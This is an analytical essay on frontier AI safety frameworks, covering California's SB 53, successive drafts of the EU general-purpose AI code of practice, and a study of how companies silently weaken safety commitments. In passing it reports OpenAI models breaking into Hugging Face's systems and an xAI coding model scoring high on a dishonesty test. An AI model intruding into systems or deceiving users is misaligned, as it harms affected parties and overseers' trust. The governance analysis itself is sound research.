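Suppose one company promises 20 specific safety checks before each release, and its competitor promises "appropriate testing". Both run the same 20 checks, and staff have a 2 percent chance of missing each one through ordinary error. The first company has about a 33 percent chance of breaking its framework on each release (1 − 0.98^20), and with four releases a year it has about an 80 percent chance of breaking it at least once. Its competitor is just as likely to miss a check but may never violate its own framework. The easiest way for the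 first company to reduce its legal risk is to rewrite its framework to match its competitor's.

A company might also have good reasons to drop its best promises. Under its old policy, Anthropic once finished evaluations three days late and judged the resulting risk minimal. If the same delay could lead to a lawsuit, a lawyer would sensibly advise the company to remove the deadline, even if it had helped keep tests on schedule.

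Under SB 1047, a vague safety protocol could have increased a company's legal risk, because protocols had to be specific enough for an outsider to check, and a court could count a poor one against the company when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. SB 53 has neither rule. Its text once included the phrase "in specific detail", which might have replaced the first rule, but the phrase was removed in September 2025.

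Companies still have some reasons to avoid vagueness. A framework has to cover all ten topics, and the state might argue that a document without real content doesn't satisfy the duty to publish. Customers, employees and journalists may also notice if a company's promises become emptier. The fines are so low that a large company could decide to leave specific promises in its framework and pay a fine if it occasionally breaks one by mistake. But a lawsuit by the Attorney General would embarrass a company far more than a $1 million fine would hurt it, so its lawyers may still be cautious about specific promises.

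Ambiguity already has some value as a defence. OpenAI relied on its framework's "ambiguous" wording in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Any company that expects such disputes therefore has a reason to leave its wording unclear.

### What the compliance documents suggest

Anthropic published a separate compliance document in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. A company with two documents can state its aims in a voluntary policy and limit its legal promises to what it is sure it can deliver.

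Anthropic's security commitments offer some evidence that this makes promises vaguer. Anthropic replaced the detailed audit plans in its May 2025 policy with a line in a companion document that calls its controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Under the old plans, an investigator could have asked to see the audit sample and the names of the experts. A cautious lawyer would prefer the newer wording, because it doesn't say how often the tests happen and a separate team within the company might count as independent.

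But the newer wording still plainly states what Anthropic does, and Zhu counts such statements as full-strength commitments. If it is part of the framework that SB 53 requires, it is also legally enforceable, unlike the older, more detailed plan. Whether the public gained depends on whether the state would ever bring a case over such a general promise.

The timing of other changes also suggests that fear of fines is not the main cause of dilution. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and added its competitor clause in April 2025, before SB 53 included any duty to publish a safety policy. Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause in February 2026, two months after publishing a separate document to comply with the law. If it had only wanted to protect itself from fines, it could have left the promise in its voluntary policy. OpenAI did not weaken its main framework when it published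 its compliance document. The framework still included the promise to halt development of a Critical model in August, when one of OpenAI's models tested that promise.

A company with two documents still faces legal risk from the voluntary one. SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could be fined for falsely saying in its voluntary policy that it tests every model. A stated intention that the company later abandons would be much harder to challenge, so the law gives companies another reason to write "we aim to" instead of "we do".

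So far, the compliance documents show that companies are willing to separate their legal promises from their wider ambitions, but not that the law caused those ambitions to shrink. A better test would be to track the same commitment before and after it became enforceable, and compare it with a similar commitment that remained voluntary.

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

In December 2026, there is still little public evidence of how well SB 53 works. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about safety incidents every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Readers won't be able to tell which companies are involved, but they should be able to see whether companies and employees are using the system at all. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

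A federal law could override both states. In 2025 an attempt in Congress to add a moratorium on state AI rules to the annual defence bill failed. That December, Trump promised an executive order to establish "One Rulebook" for AI. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Cooley advised companies that month that both states' laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. That autumn, Duball was still describing the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation.

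If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its duties, companies could again break their frameworks without a fine from California. The commitments in separate compliance documents would be especially vulnerable, because a company could withdraw the whole document once the law no longer required it. Anthropic could then drop its remaining public commitment to independent security reviews without changing its Responsible Scaling Policy.

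## The European Union's code of practice, draft by draft

In California, each company writes its own safety promises and the state enforces them. The European Union's AI Act instead gives the developers of the most capable models the same general duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes how a company can meet them. Thirteen independent experts published three drafts of the code and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. As they revised the code, they dropped a firm duty to assess discrimination, a guaranteed minimum of published information and all the performance indicators. They also weakened the rule on outside testing, then strengthened it again. The final text clearly prohibits companies from proceeding with a model whose risks are unacceptable.

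### How the code relates to the Act

The Act presumes that a model belongs in its top category if the developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quote the duties that Article 55 attaches to such models. The developer must:

- test the model, including by attacking it
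- assess and mitigate "systemic risks"
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection"

A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code covers how much risk is too much and when an outsider has to check the company's work, neither of which the Act specifies.

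Companies can show that they comply with the Act without following the code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code creates no legally binding obligations, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, and following it isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the Act provides the obligation and the code provides most of the precision. The Act also delegates enforcement to the Commission's AI Office, which can use the code to interpret the general duties.

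### Who wrote it, and who commented

The AI Office appointed the thirteen experts to chair four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2024 paper recommending that companies define risk thresholds.

About a thousand stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The AI Office received 427 submissions before the drafting began, and the chairs received 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had only two weeks to respond to the first draft and less than four to respond to the second, which came out on 19 December.

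Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups could already take part in the working groups, but when the third draft appeared, the chairs were still planning additional workshops for them. The chairs were more open about their revisions than most companies have been about theirs. They explained many of the second draft's changes in boxes beside the text and recorded which objections had come from companies.

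| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | On the list that companies must assess, if "large-scale" and "illegal" | Optional | An example to consider when looking for further risks |
| Outside assessment before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the company can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is similar to a safe one or the company can't find an evaluator |
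| Publication | Model reports | Framework and model reports or similar documents, "at a minimum" | Relevant information, "where necessary" | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" |
| Performance indicators | Planned | Provisional, some with targets | None | None |

### Where fundamental rights went

According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, the first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs merged automated research into loss of human oversight. They kept discrimination but limited it to illegal discrimination and excluded intentional misuse.

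In the third draft, the drafters made it optional for companies to assess risks to fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, quotes the drafters' reason, that these risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT replied that the other laws don't cover everything that can go wrong with a general-purpose model. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested to the Commission that the code was making optional what the law required.

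The critics had a strong legal argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. But the definition also requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. An employer can unfairly reject thousands of applicants using a small, old model, so discrimination may not always qualify as a systemic risk.

The final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a compromise, stronger than the third draft and weaker than the second. Companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types that include "risks to fundamental rights". Discrimination and privacy are among the examples that companies "will draw upon".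 A company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it must describe to the AI Office how it looked for one.

The mandatory list also affects companies that have narrowed their own frameworks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Three months later it committed to signing a code that requires it to assess harmful manipulation.

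### Outside evaluation

The first draft asked companies to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Companies objected that there were too few qualified assessors, that the testing might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted to make the testing mandatory.

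In the second draft, the chairs largely accepted the companies' argument. A company would need an outside assessor for a risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself or couldn't show that its model was no more dangerous than those already on the EU market. A large developer with a good safety team could often have avoided outside assessment by showing that its model was no more dangerous than a rival's.

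The chairs restored the general rule in March. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) required outside assessment unless the model was "sufficiently safe". The European think tank interface (2025), which supported strict third-party assessments, wrote that the question was still "fiercely contested". An industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objected that some provisions were "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements", and that the assessment industry wasn't ready to carry out others.

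The final text keeps the general rule and defines the first exception much more tightly. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model it knows well. The reference can be one of its own earlier models, or another company's if it has all the information needed to assess that model fully, including the weights, so a rival's closed model doesn't qualify. The new model also can't score meaningfully higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, so the exception is useful for a cheaper or smaller model but rarely for a company's most capable one.

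The second exception is easier to abuse. A company that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator may proceed without one, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of sufficient effort. A company could issue such a call on unattractive terms and receive no suitable applications. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the company had really tried.

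The chairs also narrowed the outside assessor's role. In the third draft, companies would obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". The final text requires only the model evaluations. An evaluator might test how much a model helps with a cyberattack, but before release nobody outside the company has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In other respects the final rule is better than anything in the company frameworks of 2025. Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, whereas the White House accord of 2026 leaves "independent" undefined. They advise that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. After release, companies must give outside evaluators access to the model unless it qualifies as similarly safe. They can't retaliate against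 evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. SaferAI had found no such promise in any framework it graded.

### What the public sees and what the AI Office sees

Companies told the chairs that publishing model reports, as the first draft proposed, was "overly burdensome" and went further than the Act. In response, the chairs' second draft allowed companies to redact sensitive commercial information and to publish a system card or similar document instead. Companies still had to publish their frameworks and some information about each model "at a minimum".

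That minimum disappeared in the next draft. Under the final text, companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company might argue that its safeguards work equally well whether or not the public can read about them, and therefore publish nothing, which the second draft would not have allowed. The AI Office could reject that argument, since outside researchers often find flaws that a company has missed.

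By contrast, companies must give the AI Office each full model report by the time they put the model on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, the results of all relevant evaluations, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If the AI Office agrees, a company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

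Google published its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model. A signatory that did the same would probably still have to send the AI Office at least an interim report by the day of release. But the final text sets no deadline for the public summary, although the second draft suggested five days. Readers in Europe may learn more from the frameworks that California's law requires large developers to publish.

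### Indicators, numbers and defined words

The second draft had dozens of provisional performance indicators. Some were useful deadlines, such as giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request. Others could have rewarded the wrong behaviour. One was that a company's regular assessments of its own framework would "yield a positive result", and the simplest way to meet that target is to assess the framework leniently.

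In the third draft, the chairs removed all the indicators and wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Removing the ones that measured paperwork was reasonable, but the code also lost some precision. The second draft suggested checking for risks during training after every two- to four-fold increase in effective computing power. Under the final text, each company runs lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" that it chooses and justifies.

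The word "appropriate" appears throughout the final text. In most company policies, it would let the company decide what to do. Samwald and colleagues limit that freedom by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A safeguard that doesn't work is therefore not appropriate, even if the company sincerely believes it does. There is still room to dispute what meets the definition, but the AI Office can take part.

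The chairs removed the RAND label from the final security rule but kept most of the standard. The third draft required protection that met "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", referring to the third of RAND's five levels. In the final text, each company sets its own goal, but the goal must cover attacks by non-state groups. The glossary describes these attacks as roughly equal to what ten experienced professionals could do in several months with up to €1 million, which closely follows RAND's description of the attackers that its third level should stop. The chairs also dropped the reference to reaching RAND's fourth and fifth levels.

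The security goal must also cover insiders, including senior managers and any spies who have infiltrated the company. Two months earlier, Anthropic had excluded all sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. A company that signs the code can't exclude insiders altogether, though it could argue about which ones it has to stop.

The rules on reporting incidents became much more exact. The second draft repeated the Act's requirement that companies report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the final text, they have two days from learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

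### A rule against proceeding

Under the third draft's commitments, companies would compare a model's risks with criteria they had set in advance and use the result "to inform the decision" about whether to proceed. This wording allowed a company to find that the risk was too high and still release the model. The draft left the details to separate measures. Under the final wording, companies "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

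This is a pause commitment, and it has no exception for reckless competitors. The company still defines "acceptable", but it must set measurable capability levels for each of the four mandatory risks, leave a safety margin and justify its criteria to the AI Office. Risk estimates are optional. This is close to what Anderljung and his co-authors had recommended.

A company could try to write a competitor clause into its criteria, arguing that a dangerous model adds little risk if a similar one is already available. It would then have to explain to a regulator why its own model's risk was acceptable, which is harder than showing that a rival's model is worse. In July 2025 Anthropic committed to signing the code, and in February 2026 it dropped its broad promise to pause. If it signed and still relies on the code, its commitment in Europe is stricter than its own policy.

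xAI's framework of June 2026 uses the code's phrase "systemic risk acceptance criteria", but the code requires measurable levels for the mandatory risks, so adopting the phrase isn't enough.

### The rules for revising a company's framework

Companies that sign the code must review their frameworks at least every twelve months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate or they aren't following it. The review has to list every case in which the company broke its framework, with the reasons.

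The second draft required companies to review the adequacy of their frameworks every six months and send each review to the AI Office. The chairs later dropped both requirements. When Microsoft halved the frequency of its own reviews, it matched a lower European minimum that would not have existed if the chairs had kept the six-month interval.

Whenever a company changes its framework, it must include "a changelog, describing how and why the Framework has been updated". It must also give the new text a version number and a date, which would stop companies from replacing a file under the same label, as Meta did in March 2025. The code's rule covers "any update", while California requires a justification only for material changes.

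After approving the update, the company has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If a company approved a looser framework on Monday 1 June 2026 and released a model under it on 10 June, California would let it explain the change after the release, but the AI Office would have the new text and the reasons by 8 June. The company doesn't need the office's approval for the change, but the office could ask questions while the company can still alter its plans.

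The code doesn't require a redline showing every change to a company's framework, and companies often leave changes out of their changelogs. The AI Office can find the omissions because it receives the old and new versions in full. The public may see only a summary of the new framework, and the code doesn't clearly require the company to publish the changelog with it.

The most important protection against dilution may be the requirement that every framework be "at least state-of-the-art". In California, a company can lower its legal standard by rewriting its policy. A signatory to the code that weakened its framework this way could be in breach even if it met every deadline and explained the change honestly. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice, so companies can't lower it just by all weakening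 their frameworks. Nobody yet knows how strictly the AI Office will apply the requirement. The chairs noted in the second draft that a state-of-the-art framework need not be the most thorough or the most conservative.

The code itself is harder to revise. According to the third draft, companies would have to sign any update, so a company could refuse a stricter version. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to present an update mechanism when it published the final text. They also acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

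### Who signed

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online summary. xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show in other ways that it met the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta's refusal to sign the code doesn't exempt it from Article 55. Mätzler, who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects them either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. But the code's changelog rule doesn't bind Meta, so Meta didn't violate the code when it gave no reasons for its 2026 changes.

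### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, it has to wait until August 2027, according to the IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. But the European fines are for breaking the Act, and a company that sends its framework to the AI Office a week late hasn't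 necessarily broken it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler reports that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

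Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, wants it to be more active. He complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The code's reporting deadline wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and could publish a blog post first and still report on time.

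The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The main changes reported by Gao and by Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) are later dates for rules on high-risk AI systems and new bans on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material. These changes don't alter the duties in Article 55, but the delay affects the reasoning behind the code. When the chairs made fundamental-rights risks optional in 2025, they relied partly on the Act's rules for AI systems to address those risks. Some of the high-risk rules now won't apply until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products won't apply until August 2028.

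## How often revisions weaken commitments, whether they say so, and why

Seven companies have published more than one version of a safety framework. When they change an existing commitment, they usually weaken it, and they clearly announce little more than a third of their changes. The best evidence is *Silent Revision*, in which Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. The reasons are harder to establish because several explanations fit the same edits.

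### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks and anything each company had published about its changes. The seven companies had made nineteen revisions in all. Zhu left seven of these revisions out of the main comparison, including five by Anthropic that had a published redline.

For each of the twelve revisions, Zhu listed every commitment in the older version and looked for the matching passage in the newer one. The company might have kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments absent from the older one, which make up 173 of the 710.

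Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, Zhu coded the change as announced. If the account named the commitment or its general subject but not what happened to it, Zhu coded the change as partly announced. Microsoft's changelog, for example, mentions "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, but not that reviews became half as frequent. If the account named neither the commitment nor its general subject, Zhu coded the change as silent. xAI published no accounts, so its four revisions count in the results on weakening but not in those on silence.

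Zhu calculates two rates of silent revision:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes in its 2025 revision. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. Its strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is therefore 57 percent (24 of 42). Its lenient rate, which excludes them, is 24 percent (10 of 42).

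Zhu counted OpenAI's competitor clause as announced, but someone with only the changelog might have called it partly announced. Recoding this one clause would raise the strict rate to 60 percent and leave the lenient rate unchanged.

### What companies changed and what they disclosed

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changed commitments weakened, removed or relocated |
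|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
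| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The last column leaves out additions, which have no earlier version to compare.

Across these eight revisions, 64 percent of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30 percent on the lenient one. Longer accounts did not guarantee lower rates. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and still had a strict rate of 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1, which ran to under 400 words, had the lowest rate. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

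As a check, Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions and found that the redline marked all five material changes, including two that the accompanying prose didn't clearly identify. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. It also withdrew the three earlier versions of its compliance document, so outsiders can't check that document's changelog against the old texts.

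Including xAI, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75 percent). Leaving out any one company keeps that share between 67 and 78 percent. The older versions contained about 540 commitments in total, so revisions weakened, removed or relocated roughly 43 percent of them.

If we include additions, weakenings are just under half of all material changes, so the 75 percent figure doesn't mean that the frameworks as a whole weakened at that rate. Meta alone added 57 commitments. But we can't tell from the counts whether the additions made up for the losses, because a new promise to publish a report and a lost promise to stop development each count as one.

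Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So companies failed to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were more likely to describe weakenings vaguely.

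Much of the gap comes from Google DeepMind, which didn't clearly announce any of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions. Without Google DeepMind, the strict figures are 65 percent for weakenings and 59 percent for strengthenings. The difference is in the same direction in five of the other six revisions, but some of those comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI, for instance, strengthened only two commitments.

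### How far to trust the figures

Zhu designed the study, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. The other coders were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which also helped with the first round of coding. Models from one company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. Their coding shows no obvious bias towards Anthropic, whose two revisions have some of the highest shares of weakening in the table.

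To test the coding, two Claude models that hadn't worked on the study recoded a sample of fifty commitments. They nearly always agreed with Zhu about whether a change was material and which way it went, but agreed much less about whether the company had announced it. On that question, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, compared with Zhu's 58, so a different coder would probably change the headline figure by only a few points.

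The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mostly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The 30 percent figure depends on giving companies credit for quite vague statements.

Zhu was generous in counting some of the changes as announced. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a promise to delete model weights as a last resort if the company couldn't secure them. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 without mentioning it in the announcement. Zhu still counted the removal as announced because Anthropic had said it was replacing its unilateral commitments with "more realistic" ones.

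Some of Zhu's other choices may be too harsh. Zhu's leading example of a silent weakening is Anthropic's original promise to pause, which Zhu matched to the passage on interim measures in version 2.0. But Anthropic still had a rule against training more capable models without the required security, so the company arguably divided the promise and weakened only part of it. Zhu also counted 54 changes as weakenings when they both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Without them, the share of weakenings is 70 percent, so this choice matters less than one might expect.

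A bigger gap is the lack of any comparison with other industries, such as banks or drug companies, which may revise their internal policies in much the same way. Zhu's figures show that readers can't rely on AI companies' accounts of their revisions, but not that AI companies are unusually secretive.

### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent out a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. The experts graded the areas they knew best and decided how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

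The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

The finding is right about Anthropic and largely right about Meta. It is less accurate about OpenAI, which still promises to halt development at its Critical level, and about Google, which had never firmly promised to pause.

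Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies for releasing their models' weights. At least one piece of the evidence was also out of date, as the grading sheets cite xAI's August 2025 framework, which xAI had replaced in December. By Zhu's count, eight of the nine material changes in that revision were additions or strengthenings, so the panel may have been a little too hard on xAI's framework.

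The panel didn't count edits, so the Index can't confirm Zhu's percentages. But the two agree about Meta, whose case shows that a company can improve its framework overall while giving up one of its most important promises. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Index even though the panel criticised its change on pausing, and Zhu found that Meta had added far more commitments than it weakened.

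### Why companies leave changes out

Zhu considers two ideas from the study of organisations. The first is from Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* and concluded that specialisation had kept any one part of NASA from seeing how the agency's small departures from the rules added up. Something similar could happen when a company revises a framework. The security team rewrites one section, the testing team rewrites another, and whoever writes the changelog lists the changes they know about. If so, the changelog should omit many changes, but it should omit strengthenings as often as weakenings.

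John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often maintain formal rules for outsiders to see while doing their work in other ways. Such an organisation would publicise additions to its rules but keep quiet about loosening them.

Zhu thinks the higher strict rate for weakenings fits Meyer and Rowan's explanation better. That is reasonable for Google's revisions, but Vaughan's explanation seems to fit most of the omissions better. Companies failed to mention strengthenings at all almost as often as weakenings. For example, OpenAI didn't list the edit that made its Critical threshold for cyberattacks easier to reach, even though listing it would have been good publicity. Companies also failed to clearly announce 62 percent of their additions, which a company that wrote its framework mainly for show would presumably have advertised.

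Meyer and Rowan's theory also predicts that companies will publish rules and then not follow them. The best example is from xAI. Gallagher reports that in August 2025, a week after adopting its 50 percent limit on dishonesty, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent on the same test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model may be greater when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do.

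Google's conduct in February 2026 is harder to judge. It had promised new evaluations for any model update with "meaningful new capabilities". It then released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the new version, and later said it had run more. It may well have tested the model properly, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

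On the other hand, OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 partly because its framework required it to, and Anthropic built better filters because its policy made them a condition of launching models. Whether a framework affects what a company does seems to vary by company and by rule, and the theory doesn't explain why.

### Competition

The ideas of Vaughan and of Meyer and Rowan help explain why companies don't announce changes, but they explain less about why companies weaken commitments. Companies often cite competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024, when they argued that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate safety commitments that reduced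 their returns.

If competition is the main cause, companies should weaken their most expensive commitments first and mention their rivals when they do. Promises to delay dangerous models fit this pattern well, as the competitor provisions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could allow standards to fall across the industry.

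Competition can also weaken a commitment without any change to its text. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, since finding them could force a slowdown. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgments as a result. GovAI reports that Anthropic cited this perverse incentive as one of its main reasons for version 3.0. The problem is real, but it's at least as good an argument for having someone outside the company do the testing as for dropping the promise to pause.

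Competition doesn't explain why companies weakened commitments that were easy to keep. Google saved almost nothing by deleting the names of its councils, and Microsoft gained little by holding one fewer discussion a year. Naver isn't racing OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable model, yet it weakened 11 of the 15 existing commitments it changed. In Zhu's data, governance had the most material changes, with 86, while 60 concerned what a company must do after a bad test result. Those figures include additions and strengthenings, so they don't show whether companies weaken the most burdensome commitments more often. Zhu has released the coding for every commitment, which could be used to check.

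### Legal exposure

In Zhu's figures, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments were weakenings before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and 72 percent were afterwards. If fear of fines led companies to weaken their promises once a law made them enforceable, that share should have risen. The comparison is rough, because different companies revised their frameworks in each period and some may have prepared for the law in advance. Only eight of the 306 changes were relocations, so companies also haven't been moving large numbers of promises into separate legal documents.

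Fear of liability better explains how companies write new documents. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance document as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Future of Life Institute is slightly more favorable in its grading sheets, noting that each level requires Anthropic to make certain arguments for safety. Even so, a lawyer worried about fines would rather the company be required to make an argument than to install a particular safeguard.

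The law's requirement to justify changes did not lead to fuller explanations either. The strict rate of silence was 60 percent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it.

### Who decides what compliance means

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws. The laws were vague, so employers decided for themselves how to comply and created policies and departments to do so. Judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked. If AI companies follow the same path, they will write the standards the state later uses to judge them.

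California's SB 53 enforces whatever framework a company publishes, so companies there already set some of their own legal obligations. They are also trying to influence future rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI and found that it gave far more detail on pre-empting other laws than on the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the bodies that would assess models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before release. Such a body could be useful, and stricter than any single company's policy, but the companies it tested would have helped to design it.

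The AI laws are too new for us to tell whether Edelman's account of the judges will hold too. Europe is a partial exception to the rest of the pattern because independent experts wrote its code of practice.

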